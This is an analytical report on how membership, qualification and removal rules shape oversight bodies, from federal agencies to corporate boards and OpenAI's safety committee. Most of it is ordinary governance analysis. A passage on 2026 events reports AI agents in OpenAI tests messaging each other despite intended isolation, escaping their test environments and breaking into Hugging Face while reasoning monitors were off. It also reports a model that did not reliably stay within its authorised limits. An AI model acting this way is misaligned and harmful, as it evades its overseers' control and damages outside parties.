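It is unsettled exactly how far Congress can go in setting qualifications for office. In 1926 the Supreme Court accepted that Congress may set them, provided they do not in effect pick the person. A 1916 law had come close to doing that by reserving a military legal post for a civilian aged 45 to 50 who had served ten years as a judge of the Philippine supreme court and two as an army captain, and who knew Spanish and Spanish law.

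### How FEMA's rule fared

All four FEMA administrators whom the Senate confirmed between 2009 and 2021 had run emergency management for a state or a large city. This is consistent with the rule working, but after Katrina any president had good reason to choose such people even without a rule.

The rule had no visible effect on who ran FEMA in 2025. In January Cameron Hamilton, a former Navy SEAL who had never been a state or local emergency manager, took a lower FEMA post that does not need Senate confirmation. The posts above his were empty, so an internal succession order made him "Senior Official Performing the Duties of the Administrator". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, found in *Department of Homeland Security* (2026) that this did not break the law on acting officials, because Hamilton never held the title of acting administrator. GAO did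 not examine whether he met the qualifications, which apply to people appointed as administrator.

Hamilton's successor, David Richardson, took over in May 2025 on the same legal basis. He had no experience of disaster management and told NPR that "FEMA's not my thing" (*He tried to eliminate FEMA*, 2026). By June 2026 the agency had had four temporary leaders. A qualification rule that covers only the permanent holder of a post gives the appointer a reason not to name one.

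President Trump then nominated Hamilton as permanent administrator, which finally tested the rule. Critics said the nomination broke the 2006 law, while the Department of Homeland Security said he met every requirement (Frank, 2026, *How a fired FEMA leader got a second chance from Trump*). Hamilton had been an emergency management specialist at the State Department, directed emergency medical services at Homeland Security, and run FEMA for 15 weeks. An appointer can therefore use a temporary post to give a candidate some of the experience that the permanent post requires.

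No senator questioned Cameron Hamilton's suitability to lead FEMA at his confirmation hearing (Los Angeles Times, *Trump's pick to lead FEMA pledges to be 'fair and reasonable'*, 2026). The Senate later confirmed him and 73 other nominees in a single 51–47 vote (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Hamilton Sworn In as FEMA Administrator*, 2026), so the full chamber never voted separately on his qualifications.

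The dispute was hard to settle because "demonstrated ability" is a matter of opinion. But the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency may not have been an executive officer or director of a company the agency regulates within the past three years, and anyone can check that. Even a clear rule needs someone to enforce it, though. The Congressional Research Service calls such provisions "not self-enforcing" and says the legal consequences are unclear if a president and the Senate ignore one.

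An earlier case shows that resistance from senators may only delay an appointment. In 2005 President Bush nominated Julie Myers to run Immigration and Customs Enforcement, a post that requires five years in law enforcement and five in management. Some senators thought she did not meet these requirements, and the full Senate did not take up the nomination. Bush appointed her during a recess, and the Senate confirmed her almost two years later.

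Congress can also waive a rule openly. The rules barred anyone who had helped a foreign government in a trade dispute with the United States from becoming US Trade Representative. Charlene Barshefsky had advised Canada on trade, so Congress passed a law in 1997 that allowed her to take the post. A waiver lets a good candidate through without weakening the rule for everyone else, and the people who grant it have to defend the exception.

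FEMA's rule was also meant to ensure competence and did not protect independence. Hamilton lacked the conventional background, yet he contradicted the officials above him in May 2025 by telling Congress that eliminating FEMA was not in the public's interest. The Homeland Security secretary fired him the next day. A more experienced emergency manager in the same post would have had no more protection from dismissal.

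### Political appointees and career managers

In *Testing Pendleton's Premise*, Lewis (2007) examined whether managers' backgrounds affect how well government programmes run. He used the grades that the Bush administration's budget office gave programmes for their purpose, planning, management and results. Programmes in federal bureaus led by political appointees received systematically lower grades than those in bureaus led by career civil servants.

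The appointees were better educated on average and had more varied careers and more management experience outside government, but none of these traits correlated with better performance. Career managers had more direct experience managing bureaus and stayed in their jobs longer, and both traits correlated with higher grades.

An administration grading its own programmes might favour those run by its appointees, so the finding that these programmes scored lower is fairly convincing. But presidents may send appointees to the most troubled or disputed programmes, which would get lower grades whoever ran them. Career managers may also be better at completing the budget office's questionnaire.

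Lewis found that impressive general credentials predicted little and that closely related experience predicted more. In AI, people with that experience usually have ties to a developer. Lewis studied people who run programmes, and people who oversee managers may need different experience.

### Partisan balance on commissions

Many US commissions have a partisan-balance requirement that allows no more than a bare majority of members (three on a five-member commission) to belong to one party. Sceptics long suspected that presidents could evade this requirement by choosing members of the other party who agreed with them.

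Feinstein and Hemel (2018), in *Partisan Balance with Bite*, tested the effect of partisan balance requirements with data on more than 500 appointees to 23 agencies, using political donations to estimate each appointee's ideology. They found that the requirements had a substantial effect, which grew as the parties moved apart. When the Democratic Party still had many conservatives, a Republican president could appoint one to a Democratic seat. Conservative Democrats are now rare, so a person's party is a good indication of their views.

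A composition rule of this type works only as well as its categories predict behaviour. Being a Democrat now predicts a good deal about how a commissioner will vote on regulation, but being an AI safety expert predicts much less about whether someone will vote to hold back a model, because safety experts disagree about how dangerous current models are. A developer required to fill one seat with a safety expert could choose one sympathetic to its views, much as presidents once chose sympathetic Democrats.

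Another weakness of partisan balance rules is that a cap on one group does not guarantee seats to any other. In March 2025 President Trump fired both Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. That left two commissioners, both Republicans, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026). The commission still complied with the balance rule, which allows up to three members from one party. A rule that required at least two members from outside the president's party before the commission could act would have been harder to get around.

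### Two accountants out of five

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise the firms that audit listed companies. Before then, accountants had largely supervised themselves. Exactly two of the board's five members must be, or have been, certified public accountants. If one of those two is the chair, that person must have stopped practising at least five years before the appointment. Members may not take payments from accounting firms, except fixed ones such as pensions.

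The minimum ensures that someone on the board knows how audits work from the inside, and the maximum prevents accountants from outvoting everyone else, though they need only one ally to form a majority. This is a more careful answer to the shortage of independent experts than excluding the industry, because it allows experts with professional loyalties to serve but limits how many votes they hold.

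However, the rule is based on licences, which are an imperfect guide to loyalty. A lawyer who spent 20 years defending audit firms could take one of the three other seats, while an accounting professor who has spent her career criticising those firms would fill one of the two accountants' seats.

Researchers cannot easily tell whether the cap changes decisions, because it has applied since the board's first day and there is no earlier period without it to compare. Even if the board's inspections have improved audits, the cause could be its legal powers or funding rather than the number of accountants on it.

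### Outsiders on research ethics boards

US regulations also require a mix of members on institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects. Under 45 CFR 46.107, a board needs at least five members with varied backgrounds. At least one must be mainly concerned with scientific areas, at least one must be mainly concerned with nonscientific areas, and at least one must have no other tie to the institution, personally or through immediate family. The same person can meet the last two requirements. Members may not take part in reviewing a project in which they have a conflicting interest, except to supply information the board requests.

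A related rule requires a majority of members, including at least one non-scientist, to be present when the full board meets to review research. The outside member does not have to attend, so a board can legally approve a study at a meeting attended only by the institution's own people.

Members can also attend meetings without having much influence. Lidz and colleagues (2012), in *The Participation of Community Members on Medical Institutional Review Boards*, observed meetings at academic medical centres and found that community members played a smaller part in reviewing studies than other members did. One or two lay people may find it hard to challenge a room of medical researchers, especially if the chair assigns the detailed reviews to specialists.

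The composition rule does not make boards reach similar decisions either. *Problematic Variation in Local Institutional Review* (McWilliams et al., 2003) followed one genetic study through the ethics boards of 31 centres, and the boards' ratings of its risk ranged from minimal to high. This suggests that bodies meeting the same written rule can apply very different standards, though it doesn't show which boards were right or what boards made up only of scientists would have decided.

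### Votes on FDA advisory committees

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions about particular drugs, then makes the final decision itself. Federal law generally bars advisers from matters that affect their own finances, but the agency can grant waivers. Members' financial ties and individual votes are both on the public record, which is rare.

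*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006) examined all 221 meetings of 16 drug committees from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of meetings, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict. Across the meetings, 28% of participants disclosed one, but only 1% of members withdrew.

The researchers found a weak link between some kinds of conflict of interest and voting. Excluding everyone with a conflict would usually have made the margin less favourable to the drug, but would not have changed the result of any vote they studied. This is less reassuring for a safety committee of four or five, where one biased vote is more likely to change the result than in a committee with a dozen or so voters. A member can also influence colleagues by what she says before they vote.

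*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used much more data, covering 1,379 members who cast nearly 16,000 votes at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Pham-Kanter grouped members by the kind of financial tie they had. The "sponsor" is the company seeking approval. The last column converts her odds into percentages, assuming that a member with no financial ties is equally likely to vote either way.

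| Member's ties | Odds of voting for the sponsor, compared with members without ties | Chance of voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 times as high | 60% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 times as high, which could be chance | 54% |
| Only a seat on the sponsor's advisory board | 4.97 times as high | 83% |

Members tied only to the sponsor favoured it, while members who also had ties to its competitors showed no clear bias. Someone who earns money from several companies depends less on any one of them. The people with the most ties may also be the specialists most in demand, who risk less by displeasing a client.

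The large figure for advisory boards is striking because a seat on one may look less compromising than owning shares. Advisers get to know the company's staff and may help shape the product, so they could come to see it from the company's side. This fits the experiments by Moore and colleagues in which taking one side's role was enough to bias people's estimates. But companies also invite people who already like their products, and nobody assigned the ties at random, so the figures can't show how much of the difference the ties caused.

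A rule that treats all industry ties alike would exclude a specialist who works for five companies along with one who depends on a single company. The distinction matters in AI, where a few developers can offer most of the paid work. Even so, an adviser to several developers might favour the industry as a whole. Pham-Kanter found no clear sign of this among the FDA's advisers, but her estimate is too imprecise to rule it out.

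Congress limited the number of conflict-of-interest waivers for FDA advisory committees in 2007, then relaxed the rules in 2012 amid concern that the agency could not fill the committees with suitable experts.

### Independence in law and in fact

All these rules are based on the assumption that legal provisions affect what members do. Researchers have tested this by scoring many institutions on their legal independence and their behaviour.

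Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, did this for regulators in Western Europe. Their companion paper, *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, had used the legal rules of 175 agencies worldwide to estimate formal independence as a "latent trait". Researchers can't observe such a trait directly, so they infer it from many items that tend to go together, much as examiners infer ability from many answers. The method used to appoint an agency's executives, a common item in older scales, did not track the trait.

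The study measured actual independence using data on who became the agencies' chief executives. Formal independence was an important predictor, as were the strength of the rule of law and the number of "veto players", the parties or institutions that must agree before a law can change. Where a government can easily rewrite an agency's statute, the agency has reason to be careful even if the current text protects it. By this reasoning, a developer's own safety rules are weakest where its board can change them alone, and OpenAI's agreement with California is stronger because it adds a second party.

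Appointments are only a proxy for independence from politicians. They may show whether politicians reward allies with the top job, but a chief executive with no political connections could still defer to ministers on every important question.

Other measures have given less encouraging results. Maggetti (2007), in *De Facto Independence after Delegation*, used questionnaires about how agencies dealt with politicians and with the companies they regulated. He found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. *The independence of regulatory authorities* takes the middle position that statutes shape an agency's autonomy without fully determining it. The findings probably differ partly because the measures do, since a law may keep party loyalists out of the top job more easily than it changes daily relations with ministers.

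In *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?*, Melton and Ginsburg (2014) examined which written protections matter for courts. They checked national constitutions for six protections: a declaration that courts are independent, lifetime appointment, a selection procedure that no single politician controls, a similarly protected removal procedure, limited grounds for removal, and protected salaries. They then compared these with a score for actual independence that combines several existing ratings of how courts behave.

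Only the rules on selection and removal were associated with greater independence in practice, and they worked together. Either might fail alone, because a judge chosen by an impartial council may still give way to a president who can dismiss her, and secure tenure also protects a judge who was chosen for loyalty.

Countries that already respect their courts may be more willing to write such protections, so the association does not prove that the written protections make courts independent. Constitutions also differ from company policies, which courts may have no power to enforce. Still, the finding raises a concern about OpenAI, whose published rules contain no procedure for choosing or removing the SSC's ordinary members.

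### Removal protection after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress now has much less room under US law to protect federal regulators from dismissal. For 90 years, Congress relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision that let it limit a president's power to remove FTC commissioners. The FTC's statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump claimed none of these when he dismissed the commission's two Democrats in 2025. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued and won in a federal district court, and the government took the case to the Supreme Court.

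The Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three on 29 June 2026 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the majority held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove at will the officials who exercise it. The FTC exercises executive power by making binding rules, deciding cases and suing companies. Dozens of other agencies have similar removal protections, which are now in doubt.

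The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. In a separate case on the same day, it upheld protection for the governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". The dissenting justices asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt. The Court left open whether the president can directly dismiss lower officials whom an agency head appoints.

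When the Court temporarily let Slaughter's dismissal stand in 2025, Justice Elena Kagan warned that the president might end both the agencies' bipartisanship and their independence, according to BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*. Feinstein and Hemel's evidence predates these dismissals, when a commissioner from the other party could usually expect to finish her term. Their result may not last if presidents can remove such commissioners as soon as they disagree.

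Congress still has other tools, including rules on membership and voting. It could forbid a commission to act without a minimum number of members, or require more than a simple majority for decisions. Suppose a five-seat commission needs four votes to act and no party may hold more than three seats. A president who fired the two opposition members would leave only three, too few to act. This protects the public only when inaction is safe. Empty seats could delay the release of an AI model if the developer needed the commission's approval, but they would help the developer if it could go ahead unless the commission objected.

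A federal AI regulator that could halt releases would almost certainly exercise executive power, so the president could probably dismiss its leaders at will. The Court left Congress more room to protect the members of bodies that exercise no executive power, which might include a purely advisory panel modelled on the EU's scientific panel on AI. Congress may therefore be able to give secure tenure only to overseers who lack the power to halt releases.

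The ruling concerns the president's power over federal officials, so it does not cover overseers inside private companies. It does not prevent OpenAI from giving SSC members fixed terms, or Anthropic from publishing the grounds for removing a trustee.

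## Cases in which membership rules were put to the test

Boeing and Facebook each settled legal claims by agreeing to binding rules about who sits on their boards. Each company later had the kind of problem its rule addressed.

### Boeing's safety director

After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, shareholders sued Boeing's directors for failing to oversee safety. In September 2021 a Delaware judge let the main claim go ahead, noting that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety at the time. The directors settled two months later. Their insurers paid the company $237.5 million, and Boeing agreed to add, within a year, a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety. It also agreed to create an ombudsperson for employees who carry out checks on the aviation regulator's behalf.

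On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX shortly after it left Portland, Oregon, but nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel so that others could repair some rivets, then put it back without the four bolts that hold it in place, and that nobody had recorded the removal.

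By then the board had plenty of relevant experience. Its members included the former head of General Electric's jet engine business and a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme. Either of them would have understood a report about missing bolts, but no such report existed. In the terms of the earlier worked example, they were well able to recognise a hazard but had almost no access to information about this one. In February 2024 an expert panel, which Congress had ordered before the accident, reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other staff on safety culture, so the lack of information probably went beyond one aircraft.

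The accident may also be weak evidence about the board, since the rule concerned one seat and the mistake happened many layers below the board. The investigators blamed poor training, guidance and oversight of factory workers, and also criticised the regulator's inspections. Such faults can take many years to develop, and a new director could hardly correct them in two. The rule might even have prevented other accidents.

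### Facebook's privacy committee

Facebook's rule did much more to protect its overseers. In July 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion to settle the FTC's claim that it had broken an earlier order on users' privacy. The new order required a privacy committee of independent directors. An independent nominating committee would choose the members, and removing a member would take a supermajority vote, so Mark Zuckerberg could not dismiss one on his own. Only the privacy committee could remove the officers in charge of the privacy programme, and an outside assessor would report to it every quarter. The order protected both the selection and the removal of members, as did the constitutions that Melton and Ginsburg associated with independent courts.

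In May 2023 the FTC alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had not fully complied. It accused Meta of misleading parents about whom their children could talk to on the Messenger Kids app, and of letting some app developers see private data for longer than it had promised. It also cited gaps and weaknesses that the assessor had found in the privacy programme. Meta called the move a political stunt and went to court to stop the proceeding.

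If the allegations are right, protecting directors from dismissal was not enough to produce a sound privacy programme. A director who is hard to dismiss can object freely, but she still needs a reason to object and something to object to. The assessor was more visibly useful, because its findings gave the FTC evidence to act on. The FTC's proposed remedy also focused more on decisions than on board seats. It would bar Meta from launching new products until the assessor had confirmed in writing that the privacy programme complied with the order.

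However, the committee could not have prevented most of the alleged problems, because the order only took effect in April 2020. The problems with Messenger Kids ran from 2017 to 2019, and those with app developers ended in mid-2020. Rohit Chopra, one of two FTC commissioners who voted against the settlement in 2019, argued that it left the company's financial incentives unchanged. His objection points to a different explanation, since a company that earns its money from personal data has those incentives whoever sits on its privacy committee.

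### Google's council and Axon's ethics board

Google's advisory council on AI had no comparable protection and almost no public rules. When Google announced the eight outside members on 26 March 2019, it did not explain publicly how it had chosen them or how anyone could challenge a choice. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of a conservative think tank, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Critics also objected to another member, the chief executive of a drone company. A third member withdrew within days, and Google closed the council on 4 April.

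A written composition rule could have helped Google. If Google had committed to a range of political opinion, it could have cited that commitment to defend James's appointment, or replaced her with another conservative if it accepted the objections to her in particular. Without a standard or a procedure for replacing one member, Google dissolved the whole body.

A membership rule probably would not have saved the council, though. The objections concerned a member's opinions, which tests of independence and expertise do not cover. Many of the employees would probably have rejected a rule that led to her appointment. Google had also invested very little in the council, so closing it was the easiest way to end an embarrassing dispute.

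In 2019 Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, followed the advice of its ethics board of outside experts not to put face recognition on its cameras. The board had no veto, so its influence depended on the company's willingness to listen. In 2022 the members voted eight to four against even a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop such drones to stop school shootings.

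Nine of the twelve members resigned within days. Just before they announced their resignation, Smith said Axon was pausing the project. The members acted as one would hope independent experts would, and their qualifications and independence made their resignation newsworthy. But they could resign only once, and doing so left the company with three advisers.

The resignations may not have caused the pause. Many people who had never heard of the ethics board disliked the idea of armed drones in schools, and Smith might have backed down anyway. The members' advice had not stopped him before they resigned, even though nobody questioned their independence. Smith could ignore the board's vote, so he had no need to appoint friendlier advisers.

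### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions to remove posts or leave them up on its social networks. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its advice on general policy does not. Members serve three-year terms, renewable twice. Trustees may remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for decisions about content.

Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust, to which it committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. It also chose the board's first four members, who then helped it choose others. Money already in a trust is hard to take back, so Meta cannot easily punish the board for one unwelcome ruling. But the board will eventually need more money, and its members know that it will probably come from Meta.

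The board's first serious test came in 2021, when Facebook asked it to review the decision to suspend Donald Trump's accounts after the attack on the US Capitol. The board upheld the suspension but objected that Facebook had set no time limit or conditions for ending it. During the review, Facebook refused to answer seven of the board's 46 questions and answered two others only in part. Some of the unanswered questions concerned whether the platform's design had helped to spread Trump's posts.

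The limits on which cases the Oversight Board can hear have mattered as much as missing answers. The board chooses from users' appeals and questions that Meta refers to it, and Meta decides which kinds of dispute are eligible. In January 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. These changes affected far more posts than the board could ever review. Three months later, the board complained that Meta had announced them hastily and outside its regular procedure.

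Meta designed its Oversight Board to hear appeals about posts, so blaming the board for failing to supervise the company is a little unfair. There is no good evidence that its funding has made members timid. The board has overturned Meta in most of its decisions, although it tends to pick difficult cases, where Meta was more likely to be wrong. Its main weakness seems to be the limits on what reaches it, which secure terms for members do not change.

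### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the whole organisation in 2023 and, unlike these bodies, could dismiss the chief executive on its own. Its rules separated directors from investors more completely than most. A majority of directors had to be independent, and the independent directors could not own shares in OpenAI's business. As TIME explains, directors also had no duty to increase shareholders' profits.

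On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. They publicly accused him of not being "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire him and any staff who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned as chief executive within five days. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

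Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was the first to sign, although she had brought complaints about Altman's management to the board. Ilya Sutskever, the director who had told Altman he was fired, also signed. Both details come from *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), in which the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 retells a book by the journalist Karen Hao.

The rule worked as written, since directors with no shares in OpenAI voted to dismiss its chief executive even though this could have cost investors billions. But the rule covered only the directors' own financial interests. TIME notes that the employees held valuable equity, at a company worth more than $80 billion, and they could leave. A board can dismiss a chief executive without anyone else's consent, but the company can't continue unless most of the staff stay. That week, the investors and employees had more power over who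 led OpenAI than the directors, who had the formal right to decide.

The directors had also been short of information long before the vote. Helen Toner, one of the four, said in 2024 that the board had learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had been released (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She told the Swiss broadcaster SRF that directors did not get what they needed to do their job and could no longer trust Altman (*Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*). This is close to what Adams and Ferreira's model predicts for an independent board, although Toner is describing a dispute she took part in.

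Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, says Sam Altman did not tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. If so, the other directors were applying an independence rule without knowing the facts it depended on. A rule that relies on members to report their own interests will often have this weakness, and penalizing omissions would help.

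Another possible explanation for the outcome is that the directors handled the dismissal badly. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board, concluded in 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion but had moved quickly, without warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond. It attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about product safety. In *OpenAI #16*, thezvi writes that Sutskever assembled about seventy pages of internal messages as evidence and sent them to fellow directors as disappearing messages because he was afraid of Altman. The board might have kept more of the staff if it had published a convincing case on the first day.

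The directors may instead have been wrong about Altman, in which case the employees corrected their mistake and the outcome was not a failure of oversight. WilmerHale found that his conduct did not require his removal. In either case, the directors' legal power was not enough to decide whether he stayed.

### The Safety and Security Committee in 2026

Three years later, OpenAI's safety oversight rested mainly with the SSC, which can halt a release under the company's agreements with California and Delaware. Its remit extends beyond releases to what its chair, Zico Kolter, called "the entire swath of safety and security issues" in an interview carried by Fortune (2025).

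In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said the committee had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of critics of OpenAI's restructuring, describes the testimony in a review and calls it encouraging, but points out that outsiders don't know when or why the committee asked for the delays.

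The events that led to the attack on Hugging Face began that same month, when AI agents in tests that OpenAI meant to isolate from each other started exchanging messages on an improvised board inside its systems. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later, and the following weekend agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

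Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the SSC heard any of these warnings. Not For Private Gain found no evidence either way on whether the committee took part in the decisions before the attack. The members made a serious mistake if managers told them in June and they let the tests continue, but they had no chance to object if managers told them nothing.

The SSC's strongest power, holding back a release, was also hard to use here because no release was pending. OpenAI was testing a research model that it used only internally, alongside a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had disabled certain safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The committee's right of approval might cover restarting such a test, but OpenAI has not published how it interprets that right.

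The committee's role is clearer after the attack. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced a review with outside advisers and "oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI repeated this three days later, while executives at other AI companies were demanding more details. Asking the committee to oversee the review was sensible, because managers would otherwise have investigated themselves. But the committee also had a stake in the findings, since a complete account would have to cover what its members knew in May and June and whether they should have asked more questions. The separate investigation by METR and Redwood Research examined how the agents behaved, not how the committee did its job.

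In August OpenAI paused some training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the attack and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's own risk framework. For two weeks OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first model to do so.

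These pauses cost OpenAI money and delayed its work, which suggests that somebody there was willing to slow down, but it is not yet clear whether the SSC played a part. Altman announced the August pause as the company's own decision, writing that "we always said we would take action". The committee may have demanded the pause, or managers may have acted first because they expected it to. Given the publicity after the attack, they might also have done the same without any committee.

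It is also unclear whether the SSC influenced the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. The decision could show whether the SSC's power matters if OpenAI disclosed who had proposed the delay and who had opposed it. Paul Christiano had joined the committee earlier that month, but the timing alone does not show that he was responsible for the delay.

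The attack itself may have had little to do with who sat on the SSC. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. OpenAI has acknowledged that its systems for monitoring models' reasoning did not run on these evaluations. The committee already had the expertise that a qualification rule would likely require for overseeing the risk of a cyberattack by AI agents. Kolter is a professor of machine learning, and Paul Nakasone, who joined in 2024, used to run the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command.

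The members may have lacked staff. All of them are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that anyone works full-time to support them. At the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and the company the part that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety researchers, so he may not have been thinking of the SSC. If he meant it generally, his view of the nonprofit's role differs from the one in its agreements with the two states.

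The coalition also questions the independence of the boards around the committee. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run companies that OpenAI names as customers on its website. The company's own board judges whether such ties matter, and even the New York Stock Exchange's fixed limit on business payments might not disqualify them as independent. Vince's bank, BNY, has revenue of roughly $20 billion a year, so it could pay OpenAI almost $400 million annually before the limit disqualified him.

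### The dismissed researchers' letter

Overseers with little staff of their own depend on employees to tell them what managers leave out. In early October, three employees who had worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, used this route, but only after OpenAI had dismissed them. They addressed a letter to the SSC and two other bodies at OpenAI, then published it. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argue that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts.

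The three deny breaking any rules. The letter says Korbak, who dealt with METR during the Hugging Face investigation, followed OpenAI's policies, which the company was still developing at the time. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring, and he says senior people supported this. Wang, who had access to an executive's email for recruiting, says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three also deny leaking information to the press about a new kind of model that would be harder to monitor.

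Korbak goes further than the letter and says he believes OpenAI fired him for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. He says the only reason OpenAI gave him was how he had communicated with METR, and that it put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

OpenAI, by contrast, said on 1 October that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. In a longer reply, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces, the company mentioned a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" and insisted that the firings had nothing to do with raising concerns. It did not say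 what the breach was, because it generally keeps employment matters private. Outsiders therefore have no documents against which to check the two incompatible accounts.

The researchers had written to the company's overseers, but the public answer came from its research leaders. The SSC may have responded privately or opened its own inquiry. But under its published rules, employees have no protected way to reach it, and it does not have to investigate when someone who reported bad news loses their job. The committee could have looked into the dismissals without taking the researchers' side, and OpenAI's account would be more credible if people outside management had seen the evidence and agreed.

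Even if OpenAI's account of the three dismissals is right, they could make staff as wary of approaching the committee as of talking to outside assessors. The letter asks OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside organisations, which would help whichever account is true.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta claims the company is a "public nuisance" because it knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. He wants a judge to order changes to its business practices and make it give up any profits from the risky ones. He apparently did not sue OpenAI for breaking its governance commitments.

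Bonta blames the attack on "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth", in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. No court has yet tested this allegation. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI developer has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since the attack and to its stronger safeguards, and said it would keep working with Bonta's office.

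Bonta alleges conduct that closely resembles a breach of the rule that OpenAI's directors must ignore profit in safety decisions. A claim under that rule would require evidence of what the directors considered, or of whether the tests ever reached them. General law on nuisance and unfair practices lets the state rely on what the company did and told the public. Bonta may have chosen it for that reason, though he may also have wanted remedies that the governance agreement does not offer.

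If this is right, even an official who can go to court would find a mission-only duty difficult to enforce. Written reasons for each major safety decision would make it easier, because an official could then check whether a deadline or a rival's product had influenced the directors. The lawsuit may produce some of this evidence anyway. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in September and complains that the company has not answered its detailed questions. A court can usually compel answers, including about what the SSC knew.

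### Why failures are easier to find

One case is enough to show that a rule can fail in a particular way. Boeing's directors were qualified but received no report about the missing bolts, so expertise on a board does not guarantee information. Legal power is not always enough either, since OpenAI's directors had all they needed in 2023 and still could not keep Sam Altman from returning as CEO after they fired him.

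Cases like these cannot be used to estimate how often the rules fail, because they came to attention through something going wrong. If 40 companies each faced a 10% chance of a serious accident and a rule halved that chance, an average of two companies would have an accident instead of four. Anyone collecting cases would find only the two companies where the rule failed, because the two accidents it prevented would leave nothing to study.

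Structures that nobody has challenged are also hard to judge. During OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he said it could not. He may have been right, but Anthropic's trust has never publicly tried to remove a chief executive against the wishes of staff and investors.

Better evidence would cover ordinary decisions as well as disasters, including how often an oversight body asked for a delay, what it had seen, and whether managers agreed. The SSC's two formal requests for delay are a start, but they became public only because Musk sued Altman and a lawyer questioned Kolter under oath.

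## How the rules should differ for boards inside AI developers

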